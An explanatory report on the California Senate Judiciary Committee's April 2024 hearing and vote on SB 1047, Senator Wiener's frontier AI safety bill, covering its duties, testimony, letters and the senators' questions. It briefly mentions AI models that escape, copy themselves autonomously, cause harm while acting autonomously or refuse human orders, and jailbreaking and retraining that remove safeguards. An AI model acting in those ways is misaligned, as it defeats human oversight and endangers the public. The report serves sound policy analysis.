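# The California Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing and vote on SB 1047, April 2, 2024

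## What did SB 1047 require when it reached the Senate Judiciary Committee?

SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee held the first hearing on the bill on April 2, 2024. The committee passed it by 9 votes to 0, with two members not voting, and sent it to a second committee.

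### The route through the legislature

A California bill starts in its author's house. The Senate's Rules Committee assigns it to one or more policy committees, which judge its substance. If the bill would cost the state money, as SB 1047 would, it then goes to the Appropriations Committee. It next needs the votes of 21 of the 40 senators on the floor. The 80-member Assembly repeats the process, and if it changes the text, the Senate must agree before the governor can sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, according to the California Senate's *Glossary Of Terms*.

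To pass, a bill needs votes from a majority of a committee's full membership, according to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*. The Judiciary Committee had eleven members, so SB 1047 needed six ayes, and not voting had the same effect as voting no.

The Rules Committee sent SB 1047 to two policy committees, Judiciary and Governmental Organization, on February 14. *Senate Resolution No. 65* (2024), the rule then in force, assigned bills on the structure of state government to Governmental Organization, which fits SB 1047 because it would have created a new state office. The same rule assigned Judiciary bills that amend the Civil Code and several other codes, none of which SB 1047 touched, along with bills on courts, claims, privacy and consumer protection. The bill probably went to Judiciary because its enforcement relied on civil suits by the Attorney General,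 with damages, penalties and joint and several liability, under which any one of several liable parties can end up paying the whole sum.

Before a hearing, a committee's staff write an analysis for the members that explains how the bill would change existing law and lists its supporters and opponents. The analysis of SB 1047 was the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which is 38 pages long. It bears the initials CK, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Agenda* (2024) for April 2 lists a deputy chief counsel with those initials, Christian Kurpiewski.

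### From SB 294 to the text of March 20

Senator Scott Wiener had tried out the idea the previous September with SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act. It was an intent bill, which lawmakers use to state what they hope to enact and collect comments, and which cannot yet move through the normal process. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, from his office, described a plan with most of the later bill's parts. The plan would use computing power to determine which companies it covered. Those companies would test their models for dangers, disclose their plans to the state, and be liable for damage from foreseeable risks. Cloud companies would check the identity of their largest customers. The plan also included a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which SB 294 placed in the state's university system. Wiener's office had consulted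 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, named three sponsors. In Sacramento, a sponsor can be a private group that develops a bill and campaigns for it. These three had rather different interests. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the organization behind a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice is a youth group. Economic Security California worried about Amazon, Google and Microsoft's hold on cloud computing and large models, which helps to explain why a safety bill also contained rules about prices.

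The committee heard the version of the bill that Wiener had amended on March 20, the second of twelve in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). A comparison with the February text in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) shows several concessions to developers and researchers. The amendments excused some honest mistakes, required fewer incident reports for models that a developer had found safe, and let operators of computing clusters give academics a discount. They also rewrote the definition of the models that the bill would regulate.

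### Which models, and which dangers

A model could qualify as a "covered model" under the bill in either of two ways. The first was if training it took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of arithmetic by a computer, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models above the same threshold.

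The other test was based on performance. A model qualified if its developer had used enough computing that one could reasonably expect it to match a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024 on the benchmarks (standard tests) commonly used for leading models. This test was meant to account for more efficient training. If better methods later gave the same results with a tenth of the computing, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would fall below the first test's threshold but meet the second. The comparison stayed fixed at what 10^26 FLOP could achieve in 2024, even if that level of performance later became ordinary.

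Counsel at the California Senate Judiciary Committee asked who would decide which benchmarks counted, which the bill did not specify. The first test also included the words "in 2024", which could be read literally to exclude any model trained later. Counsel considered this a drafting error, and Wiener agreed to remove the words.

As far as anyone knew in March 2024, the bill covered no existing model. In a statement that counsel quoted, Wiener wrote that the largest models were believed to have used about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The leading systems included OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Wiener argued for setting the threshold just above them because a model's average performance rises predictably with computing power, but its performance on any one task is harder to predict. Safety testers had not found hazardous capabilities in current models,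 but they had seen warning signs. He thought nobody could rule out such capabilities in the next larger models without testing.

Senator Scott Wiener also estimated that training a covered model cost more than $100 million at the time, a figure his office had already used in February. The March 20 text contained no dollar threshold for covered models, so a fall in the price of computing would have brought cheaper models under the bill. Later amendments added a cost condition.

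What developers had to look for was a hazardous capability. A covered model had one if somebody could use it to bring about any of the following, and if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones;
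- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously, through conduct that would break the state's Penal Code if a human did it;
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill called these outcomes "critical harms." A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to bring it out. This made the task much harder for developers, who had to consider what others could turn the model into as well as the model they had built.

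### One developer's path through the duties

A company about to train a new model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of $100 million excluding labor, would bear the bill's main duties because the model is not a derivative model. The bill uses that term for a copy or modification of an existing model, or a combination of one with other software.

Before training starts, the company must decide whether it can make a positive safety determination, a finding that it can reasonably rule out a hazardous capability, or anything close to one, after allowing a margin for safety and for later modifications. In deciding, it must follow all "covered guidance", a broad category that includes guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the new state office, the standards of standard-setting bodies, and industry best practices. The company may also make the determination if its model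 will score lower on every relevant benchmark, and have no greater general capability, than either a model that already has such a determination or a smaller model that is plainly harmless. This option would help a company that is behind the leaders, but not one building the most capable model yet.

If the answer is yes, the company certifies its reasons to the state under penalty of perjury. If the company made a good-faith error, the bill treats it as having complied, provided that it reports the error within 30 days of finishing training and stops operating the model until the missing safeguards are in place. Another clause limits this protection by barring companies from relying on an unreasonable determination. A determination is unreasonable if it overlooks a danger that a comparable developer, or one of several official and independent testing bodies, had identified by the time of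 release. A company could act in good faith and still fail that test, so the courts would have to decide how the two clauses fit together.

Counsel expected most developers to answer no at this stage. The bill did not forbid them to go on, although its opponents read it that way. Instead, the company has to put safeguards in place before training and keep them until it can make the determination:

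1. It protects the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers. The main thing to protect is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with a copy can run.
2. It builds the capability for a full shutdown of the model, including all copies and derivatives on computers in the custody or control of "a person". The text did not say "the developer". Taken literally, a company that had published its weights would need some way to switch off copies on strangers' machines.
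3. It implements all covered guidance.
4. It writes a safety and security protocol and gives the state a copy. The protocol has to name the tests and the results that would rule out a hazardous capability, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and the conditions that would call for a shutdown. Senior staff must see that employees follow it, with audits, and the company reviews it every year.

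The only outright prohibition at this point is that a company may not begin training a model if there is still an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.

After training, the company tests the model and considers the same question again. If it makes a positive determination, it must then certify this to the state, with the test methods and results, within 90 days and no more than 30 days after release. If it still cannot make the determination, it may release the model only if it has reasonable safeguards to prevent people from causing critical harm with the model or its derivatives, sets reasonable requirements for those who build on the model, and ensures, as far as reasonably possible, that any harm can be traced to the model and the user responsible. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains, it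 may not release the model.

The bill's requirements depended heavily on what counts as reasonable, as negligence law often does. Counsel thought the word "reasonable" appeared in so many definitions and standards that it was hard to say what the bill required.

The duties continue after release. Each year that the model remains without a positive determination, the chief technology officer or someone more senior must sign a certification of compliance. It describes the hazardous capabilities that the model has or may have, and the risk that the protocol will be insufficient. The company must also report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. Incidents include sustained unsafe behavior that no user asked for, the theft or escape of the weights, and the critical failure of controls on a hazardous capability.

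### Enforcement

The March 20 text required the Attorney General to sue ("shall commence a civil action") if the Attorney General had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the law. The staff analysis described this more loosely, as an authorization to sue.

The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one. If the imaginary company spent $100 million on its model and another $50 million on salaries, it would face up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for any later one.

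Ten million dollars is a fiftieth of the smallest cyberattack loss on the bill's list of harms, so the other remedies mattered more. A court could award damages to the people harmed and order a full shutdown. It could issue an injunction or order the company to delete the model and its weights only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a condition the bill did not attach to the penalties. If a group of companies had structured itself to avoid liability, and that structure would prevent recovery, the court was to disregard the structure and hold the affiliates jointly and severally liable.

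### Clusters, prices, whistleblowers and two state projects

SB 1047 placed some duties on the operators of computing clusters. It covered clusters with a network speed above 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that capacity, a cluster takes about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, payment method and IP addresses, and assess whether the customer intended to deploy such a model. The operator also had to repeat these checks every year, keep the records for seven years and be able to carry out a full shutdown in an emergency.

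Cluster operators, and developers who sold access to covered models, also had to publish uniform prices and refrain from unlawful discrimination. Wiener presented this as a way to give startups the same opportunities as larger firms. Developers could not stop employees from telling the Attorney General about suspected violations or punish them for doing so.

Developers would send their certifications and incident reports to a Frontier Model Division within the California Department of Technology. The division would publish summaries of what it received, advise the Attorney General on possible violations and accredit outside firms to certify that developers were following good practice. It would charge fees to cover its costs. It would also issue its own guidance, and because developers would have to follow all covered guidance, the division could in effect add to their duties without a new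 law.

Responsibility for CalCompute had moved from the universities to the same department, which was to hire consultants to create it. The consultants would plan a publicly owned cloud for research into the safe deployment of large models, with access for people outside the big companies. The department could accept private donations toward the cost, but the provision would take effect only if a state budget set aside money for it.

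## Who testified for and against the bill, and what did they argue?

Senator Thomas Umberg, the committee's chair, allowed each side two main witnesses on SB 1047, with two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). Anyone else in the room could come to the microphone and give a name, an affiliation and a position, which Umberg called "me too" testimony. People had asked him for more time on the bill. He agreed that it was among the year's most important and thought that whatever California did would set the rules for the country. But he kept to the usual format because the bill had a long way to go and people could send letters. Most of the detailed argument is in those letters.

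The transcript misspells several names. "Jess Meyers" is Jess Miers, and "Meter" is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. "Neowe Pajona" is almost certainly Naomi Padron, who signed the opponents' main letter for the same trade association.

### Wiener's opening

Wiener began by saying that good safety enhances innovation. He praised the use of AI to discover a new antibiotic and to read ancient manuscripts too fragile to open, then warned that reckless development of the most powerful models could threaten critical infrastructure or lead to new biological weapons. He said the bill would require basic precautions, such as safety tests before release and protection against hackers. He described its computing threshold, 10^26 FLOP, as "really, really big and powerful" and said the bill would cover only models larger than any that existed.

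He also replied in advance to the argument that Congress should handle the matter. He said that would be great, but asked how many laws Congress had passed on social media and data privacy. He thought California had to act because Congress was paralyzed and the legal future of President Biden's executive order was in doubt.

Wiener did not mention the positive safety determination, the perjury clause or the penalties. The opponents' letters dwelt on all of these.

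### The witnesses

Sneha Revanur, the 19-year-old leader of Encode Justice, spoke first in support. She had founded the group in 2020 while growing up in San Jose. She compared AI with social media, which lawmakers had failed to rein in while her peers became addicted to screens. To show how fast AI was moving, she cited OpenAI's Sora, which makes realistic video from a short written prompt, and Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice from a short recording. Neither had much to do with the bill, because a fake video or a cloned voice would matter under SB 1047 only if it helped cause harm on the scale of a $500 million cyberattack.

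Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, spoke more directly about the harms the bill addressed. He said that four years earlier OpenAI's GPT models had struggled to count to ten, and that AI systems now wrote software and steered robots. He cited the Biden administration's concern that the next generation of large models could enable new cyberattacks on infrastructure or help people develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. He also named two of the bill's supporters, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on neural networks.

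Chris Painter, METR's policy director, came to answer technical questions, but nobody asked him any. The committee received METR's view in a letter from the Center for AI Safety. METR had written that it was "no longer obvious" that systems more capable than Claude and GPT-4 would be unable to copy themselves autonomously or cause catastrophic harm.

Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. Daylami said the Chamber shared the goal of safe AI but found the bill unworkable because its central terms were vague, some of its requirements might be technically impossible, and it held developers responsible even when a third party defeated a model's safeguards. Daylami added that the bill could leave Californians more vulnerable by holding back AI that might protect them from dangerous models built elsewhere.

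Jess Miers, senior counsel at the tech industry association Chamber of Progress, argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI, not the development of models. Miers said that under the bill, developers would be expected to foresee misuse before they knew what a model could do, and that even developers did not fully understand how their models reached decisions. Miers ran out of time while arguing that the bill protected big technology companies, a charge Umberg later returned to.

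Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, the bill's third sponsor, and Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute registered support without arguing for the bill. The institute had organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. Dylan Hoffman of the trade group TechNet, Padron for the Computer and Communications Industry Association, and Nicole Young, who gave no affiliation, registered opposition.

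### Who wrote in

The staff analysis for the Senate Judiciary Committee listed 41 supporters, including the three sponsors, and nine opponents. Counsel described the supporters as a host of tech companies and labor organizations, but the list includes only one labor organization, a district council of iron workers. Many of the others are AI startups, investment firms or AI safety groups.

The count somewhat understates the opposition, because the opponents were mostly large associations. CalChamber's representative told the next committee that CalChamber alone had nearly 15,000 members (CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization*, 2024). Eight of the nine opponents, including CalChamber, signed a single letter (CalChamber, 2024), and the ninth, Chamber of Progress, sent its own. So Umberg could say he had received only two letters of opposition, along with "a bazillion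 phone calls."

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft appear on neither list under their own names. Wiener told the committee that Chamber of Progress counted Google, Meta, Amazon and Uber among its members. All four did fund the group, and Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021) named them among its first partners, with Meta still called Facebook. But they did not vote on its policy, and the group's profile in the National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress* adds that they have no veto. Its letter is therefore weak evidence of what Google or Meta thought of the bill. CalChamber's coalition also had ties to AI developers. CalChamber wrote in its *Floor Alert* (2024), sent that August, that many of its members had signed the White House's voluntary commitments on AI safety.

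The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, is also missing from both lists, although its letter is dated March 26, the same day as the CalChamber coalition's (EFF 2024). EFF offered to support the bill if Wiener reduced it to CalCompute, the public computing cluster. It found the safety rules confusing and thought that a focus on future catastrophes distracted from harms that AI was already causing. It also worried about the state's access to the customer records that operators of computing clusters would have to keep.

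CalCompute, the computing cluster proposed in the bill, was the one part that almost everyone liked. Chamber of Progress (2024) called it "commendable" in a letter that otherwise rejected the bill. The Future of Life Institute also liked it, but warned that if the cluster depended on private donations, the money would probably come from the companies the bill was meant to regulate.

The institute also wanted a stricter bill. It asked Wiener to drop the $500 million threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, which it considered very high and extremely hard to assess in early tests. It wanted the state or certified outside auditors to check developers' compliance, so that large companies would not be "grading their own homework." Counsel wrote that relying on independent audits might prove critical.

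Chamber of Progress dismissed the dangers themselves as "speculative fiction" with no basis in reality. Counsel objected that leading researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Hinton had endorsed SB 1047 as a "very sensible approach" and asked for legislation "with real teeth." Bengio called it practical and a major step toward what he had recommended to legislators. Endorsements cannot settle how large the risk is, but they make it hard to maintain that the people who wrote the bill had imagined it. They are also weak evidence that the bill's rules would work, and the opponents' case was stronger on that point.

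### Did developers have to prove a model safe before training it?

CalChamber's coalition argued that the bill would make it impossible to train a frontier model. In its letter, the coalition wrote that developers would face a "perpetual catch-22" because they have to train a model to test it, but could not begin training until they had determined that the model was safe.

Counsel replied that the coalition had misread the bill. Before training, a developer had to "determine whether it can make" a positive safety determination. The same words appear in the April 8 version, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). A developer that decided it could not make one could still train the model once its safeguards were in place.

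Counsel was right about the text, and the coalition seems to have noticed. It dropped the catch-22 paragraph from its next letter, dated May 8, which the Software and Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), put on its website. The coalition now described the bill's earlier text much as counsel had, but still told senators in the letter's first sentence that developers had to "make" the determination before training. Another group of opponents also wrote, in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, that developers would have to guarantee against misuse "even before training begins." CalChamber still wrote in *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025) that the bill had sought guarantees that models would never cause certain harms.

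Miers made a better argument at the hearing. Without claiming that the bill banned training, Miers said developers would have to anticipate risks before they knew what a model could do. The bill did require that, because it barred training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, and someone would have to estimate that risk before the model existed. Wiener himself had defended the computing threshold by pointing out that a model's performance on any one task is hard to predict. That is a good reason to test new models, but it also makes risk estimates before training less reliable.

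### Should the law regulate developers or users?

Both opposition letters objected to holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models. CalChamber's coalition wanted liability to fall on "the user who intended to do harm." Miers, adapting a saying from cybersecurity, argued that if developers build a model, people will hack it.

EFF borrowed an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A phishing email is an ordinary email that leads to a malicious website or attachment, so a model can avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. The example works well for phishing, but phishing would seldom cause harm on the scale SB 1047 addressed. It works less well for weapons, because a working recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous whatever the user intends, even though much of the chemistry behind it has innocent uses.

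Daylami told the committee that developers would be liable for failing to block "any and all conceivably harmful uses." That overstated the bill, which covered only very large harms and required reasonable safeguards, so a developer would not have violated it merely because someone got past those safeguards. The bill also left existing law in place, so a user who caused harm would still have been liable. Wiener told the next committee that he was not asking for perfection and that nobody could reduce the risk to zero.

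The coalition had a stronger point about jailbreaking, the practice of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The bill also counted capabilities that a model would show only after outside experts modified it, so a developer could not make a positive safety determination merely by showing that its model refused dangerous requests. This rule was sensible because anyone who obtains a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing. But it was hardest on developers who publish their weights, because they cannot control later changes or shut down other people's copies. In his opening statement, Wiener offered them an advisory council to support safe open-source development, but this would not have changed their duties.

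The coalition also argued that, to report safety incidents, developers of open models would have to monitor everything people built with them. This argument was less convincing because, by the coalition's own account, the duty to report began only when a developer learned of an incident or of facts that pointed to one.

### Would the bill protect the largest companies?

In its letter, Chamber of Progress argued that exempting derivative models from the bill's main duties favored companies already in the market. It said fewer rivals would appear because businesses could avoid those duties by building on an existing model instead of training a competing one from scratch.

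Umberg asked one of the opponents to explain the claim. Wiener remarked that big companies tended to make this argument. Miers replied that a derivative model was one "pretty much already in the marketplace," and a non-derivative model was a new entrant. Miers also cited Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and argued that although only the largest companies could afford 10^26 FLOP in 2024, newcomers would soon be able to.

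Umberg called this a legitimate concern and invited the opponents to send him wording to fix it. Wiener rejected the premise, saying that he represented perhaps the largest concentration of AI startups in the world and would never favor large companies over them. He offered to have Calvin respond, but Umberg preferred to wait for the opponents' wording. Wiener then said he was not promising any amendment on the point. Three weeks later, he listed his amendments for the next committee, and none concerned derivative models.

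Miers got the bill's definition of a derivative model wrong. The definition depended on whether a model drew on an existing one, not on who made it or when. It excluded any "entirely independently trained" model, so if Google had trained its next model from scratch, that model would have been as non-derivative as a startup's. CalChamber's coalition complained that the bill covered any fine-tuning by customers, which is nearly the opposite of Chamber of Progress's complaint.

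The argument in the letter was more careful than the answer at the hearing. The bill made it easier to adapt an existing model than to train a new one, which gave small companies some reason to remain customers of the large ones. How much this would matter depended on the cost of the duties. Counsel quoted Wiener's answer that the duties fell on a handful of developers whose models cost more than $100 million each to train, and that the vast majority of startups would have no new duties at all. A company able to spend that much could probably afford some safety testing. Neither side raised another weakness in the exemption, which was that the definition set no limit on how much a developer could add to an existing model before it stopped being a derivative.

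Miers was right that the number of covered companies would grow. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost $12.5 million in 2030, and the version of the bill before the committee would still have covered the model. EFF also worried that vague rules would leave only the richest companies able to work out how to comply.

Wiener's remark about who was making the argument was a fair comment on motives, but it did not answer any of this. He also pointed to the startups that supported the bill, but most of them had little at stake because the bill would not have regulated them. His best evidence was Imbue, an AI startup listed as a supporter. He told the next committee that the bill would apply to Imbue and that the company supported it without qualification.

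### State or federal rules?

CalChamber's coalition argued the federal government was already dealing with the problem. Biden's executive order required developers of the riskiest models to notify the government when training them and to share the results of safety tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was writing guidelines for such tests. The coalition wanted California to wait for the federal AI Safety Institute to finish its work, because it said a patchwork of state rules would confuse developers and encourage them to move elsewhere.

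The bill followed the federal rules closely in some respects, including its computing threshold and its reliance on federal guidance. Counsel thought its safety provisions generally matched the federal order's focus, and noted that seven leading companies had already promised the White House to test their models and protect the weights. But the bill's concept of a hazardous capability was new, and the Frontier Model Division could issue its own guidance. The coalition therefore had reason to expect some differences, which would probably have grown as both governments added rules.

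Wiener replied that an executive order is not a law. A president could revoke it "in a heartbeat," he told the next committee, and Congress had passed nothing to replace it. States had for years been filling what the Carnegie Endowment (2024) called "a perceived vacuum of congressional inaction" on technology. The coalition's case for waiting depended on unfinished federal work that a new president could stop.

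## What did the senators ask, what was amended and how did they vote?

Five of the committee's eleven members commented on SB 1047: Dave Min, Roger Niello, Aisha Wahab, María Elena Durazo and the chair, Thomas Umberg. None of them disputed that powerful AI could be dangerous. They mostly worried about whether California could carry out the bill, and Umberg also worried about how courts would interpret it.

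### Could the state do this well?

Min, who said he came from a banking background, compared regulating AI with regulating large banks. In both cases, he said, regulators have to measure complicated, changing risks as well as enforce the rules. People often see state banking regulators as less competent than federal ones, partly because states pay less. He thought nobody was pleased with how California's regulators had handled the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve pays well to recruit the best people, and he expected AI regulators to need similar talent.

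Min feared that California would end up with a checklist if it didn't have the money for that. Companies would tick the boxes and announce that they had complied, which could make it harder for other states or the federal government to write better rules.

Wiener replied that every regulator has critics and that California could do excellent public work. He cited the University of California as an example, though he admitted that it was not a regulator. His better argument was that the bill asked much less of the state than banking law does. Some people had wanted the state to license developers or approve models before training or release, but he had included neither requirement. Companies would have to test their models for dangers, such as the ability to shut down the power grid for six months, and the Attorney General could sue companies that didn't.

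That would reduce the state's workload, but the Frontier Model Division would still need experts to write its guidance and notice when a company's tests were too weak. The Judiciary Committee's counsel had also suggested building up the division's resources because oversight would require so much technical knowledge.

Wiener said that Congress could override a California statute at any time. Min followed up on whether Congress would want to. He said that if the bill turned out to be weak or easy to work around, the lobbyists who opposed it might come to like it. They could then tell Washington that California already had a strong law and that the matter belonged to the states. He had seen people make that argument before.

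Wiener answered by citing his 2018 net neutrality law, SB 822, which barred internet providers from favoring some online traffic. Lobbyists had told him to leave that to Congress too, and six years later Congress had still not acted. This was a good reply to people who wanted California to wait, but a weaker one to Min, because Congress had also failed to act after California passed its law.

Min said he would vote for the bill because AI would make huge advances in another year. But he warned that the state was being too ambitious if it thought it could do all this well. He asked Wiener, who chaired the Senate's budget committee, to consider a version limited to the state's strengths. Min suspected that the budget would force cuts anyway.

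### Could one state make a difference?

Niello, a Republican, complimented Wiener for taking on the subject but doubted that California could do much alone. He argued that when the state had acted before Congress on other issues, its rules could at least work within its borders, but that its AI rules would not stop the harm if the other 49 states and the rest of the world did nothing. He took that harm seriously, and recommended the scene in *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which the computer HAL refuses an astronaut's order.

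Wiener said that ideally Congress would act and the large countries, including China, would sign a treaty. He welcomed an AI safety agreement that the United States and Britain had just signed, but said the rules eventually had to become law. He thought California was a good place to start because so much AI development happened there. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all headquartered in the state, so a California law would reach the companies behind the leading models of the time. Niello was right that it would do little about a dangerous model from a country that ignored California's courts.

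Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice had testified that all eyes were on California, and Niello thought a California law might therefore guide others. For that reason he would not vote no, but he still questioned too much of the bill to vote yes.

### A starting point, and who gets left out

Wahab agreed with Min that governments could not compete with private companies for technical staff, and said that ransomware had hit cities across the Bay Area. But unlike Min, she concluded that the state should invest and start somewhere, because in her years of working in technology she had often seen policy fall behind it. She considered the bill's $500 million damage threshold very high, and pointed out that an outage at one big cloud provider affects everyone who depends on it.

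She also answered doubts about whether anyone could make a positive safety determination. Local governments already ask for environmental impact reports and other assessments before construction, she said, and they are still improving them. The comparison was a reasonable defense of requiring assessments before all the methods are settled, but weaker evidence that developers could rule out a hazardous capability, because an impact report can describe a risk without excluding it. Wahab asked Wiener no questions and offered to move the bill.

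Durazo was concerned about equity. She said millions of Californians still had no simple internet connection, which she found shameful in a state that was supposed to be ahead of the world. Unless lawmakers deliberately included everyone, she said, AI would widen existing gaps in education, health care and access to information, and its power would stay in a few hands. She had no specific amendment to suggest, but asked Wiener to have his experts work on it.

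Wiener called this a really important point. He mentioned Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's separate bill on algorithmic discrimination and listed the parts of SB 1047 that he thought made things fairer: CalCompute, the pricing rules and the whistleblower protections. These would mainly have helped researchers, startups and employees of AI companies. None would have connected households to the internet, so Durazo's main complaint went unanswered except for a promise to keep working on it.

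### Umberg's list

Umberg had to leave before the vote. He had already discussed several concerns with Wiener in private, and he raised them again so that the answers would be on the record.

He first said that, given the budget and the state's own problems with technology, he did not believe California could have every part of the bill running by January 1, 2025. Wiener agreed that some parts could start later, which might also help with the budget, but he wanted the safety testing to begin very quickly. Staggering the start dates would take some care, because developers could test their models without the Frontier Model Division but would have nowhere to send their certifications until it existed.

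Umberg next said the bill was a bit vague about which models it covered and what guidance developers had to follow. He suspected the vagueness was meant to keep the law flexible. He had also heard that FLOP would soon be an outdated metric, and CalChamber's coalition had written that thresholds based on it would be obsolete within a year.

Wiener defended the wording. He said the performance test would still cover a model that used less computing but was just as powerful, and that the list of harms ended with a category for others of similar severity. If lawmakers were too precise, he said, "then we lock ourselves in." He was open to debating the $500 million figure. He did not discuss "covered guidance," which was probably the vaguer of the two terms. He had told counsel earlier that it was not yet possible to specify all the right guidelines or the organizations that would write them. That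 was an honest reason to leave the term open, but it did not help companies that would have to follow all of the guidance.

Umberg suggested letting the Frontier Model Division change the metrics, since lawmakers in 2024 could not know which ones would suit later models. Wiener had not really considered this but thought it worth discussing. An agency can act faster than the legislature, but the change would have given more power to the kind of state regulator whose competence Min had just questioned. Later versions of the bill required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model.

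#### When could the Attorney General sue?

The bill relied on the Attorney General having "reasonable cause" to believe that someone was breaking the law. Umberg asked, "lawyer to lawyer," what that meant, and offered two established standards from criminal procedure for comparison, reasonable suspicion and probable cause. Police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly and probable cause, which is harder to show, to make an arrest.

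Wiener conceded that the bill did not define "reasonable cause." He said the Attorney General can normally sue without meeting any particular threshold, as long as the suit is in good faith and not frivolous, and the court then decides whether there was a violation. He had added the term to set some minimum. He was willing to define it or take it out, and Umberg added that Wiener could replace it with one of the established standards.

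Both men treated the phrase as a limit on the Attorney General. Neither mentioned that the March 20 text also said the Attorney General "shall" sue on finding reasonable cause. Under that wording, an unclear standard would have determined when a lawsuit was compulsory.

#### Who pays when the main culprit is abroad?

Umberg's most detailed objection was to joint and several liability. He asked whether a $10 million company should have to pay for the failure of a $100 billion company that no longer existed. Wiener wanted to prevent the reverse problem, in which a company could avoid paying because a jury had put 80 percent of the blame on someone overseas. Umberg then gave a more extreme case, in which a party in the United States has to pay for everything even though it is 1 percent at fault and a party abroad is 99 percent at fault.

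Suppose the damage is $500 million, the lowest figure on the bill's list of harms, and the American party's share is $5 million. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the entire $500 million from the American party, which then has to try to recover the other $495 million from the party abroad. If each party owes only its own share, the victims get $5 million from the American party and have to pursue the foreign party themselves. If nobody can collect from abroad, joint and several liability can be harsh on a minor defendant, as in Umberg's example, and limiting each party to its own share can be harsh on the victims, who would lose $400 million in Wiener's example. Wiener promised to work on guardrails against extreme cases.

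The two senators were talking about damages, but counsel's analysis describes the rule as applying to penalties, which would be much smaller. For a model that cost $100 million to develop, the maximum penalty for a first violation was $10 million, so a defendant 1 percent at fault might pay $10 million instead of $100,000. The bill's other joint liability rule was not limited to penalties, but it covered only affiliated companies, so it would not have applied to an unrelated American company with 1 percent of the blame. Umberg's worry about fairness was still valid for penalties, but his example made the bill sound more severe than its text was, and Wiener did not correct him.

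#### Honest mistakes, juries and punishment

Umberg also saw a tension between the bill's clauses on good-faith errors and unreasonable safety determinations. He said a developer that relied on its determination and turned out to be wrong might well have made a good-faith error. Wiener agreed that the clauses needed "some massaging and harmonization."

Another point concerned jury instructions, which tell jurors what law to apply. The Judicial Council, which sets policy for California's courts, normally develops them. The bill told the Frontier Model Division to draft instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a model's hazardous capability, and to submit them to the council. The division was to consider factors such as how rigorous a developer's safety protocol was compared with those of similar developers, and whether the developer had followed it. These factors could have influenced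 how juries understood reasonable care, so it mattered who wrote the instructions. Wiener said he would never want to step on the council's toes. Umberg needed a fairly small change, because the division was only supposed to propose the wording.

Acting on Umberg's point about punitive damages would have made the bill tougher. Courts award these on top of compensation for the victims, to punish the defendant, and the bill did not mention them. Wiener thought they should be available against, for example, someone who deliberately built a model to shut off the country's water systems. He seemed to assume that civil courts could already award them in such a case. Umberg told him that courts could not do so for violations of this statute unless the bill provided for it, and Wiener agreed to work on it.

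Umberg told the room that Wiener was committed to resolving all of the issues, and Wiener confirmed it. Umberg then asked about the claim that the bill favored big companies, the one concern on which Wiener refused to promise an amendment.

### The three amendments

None of those promises changed the bill that day. The committee voted on the March 20 text with three small amendments, which Wiener had accepted at the start of his presentation. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), the Senate made those amendments on April 8.

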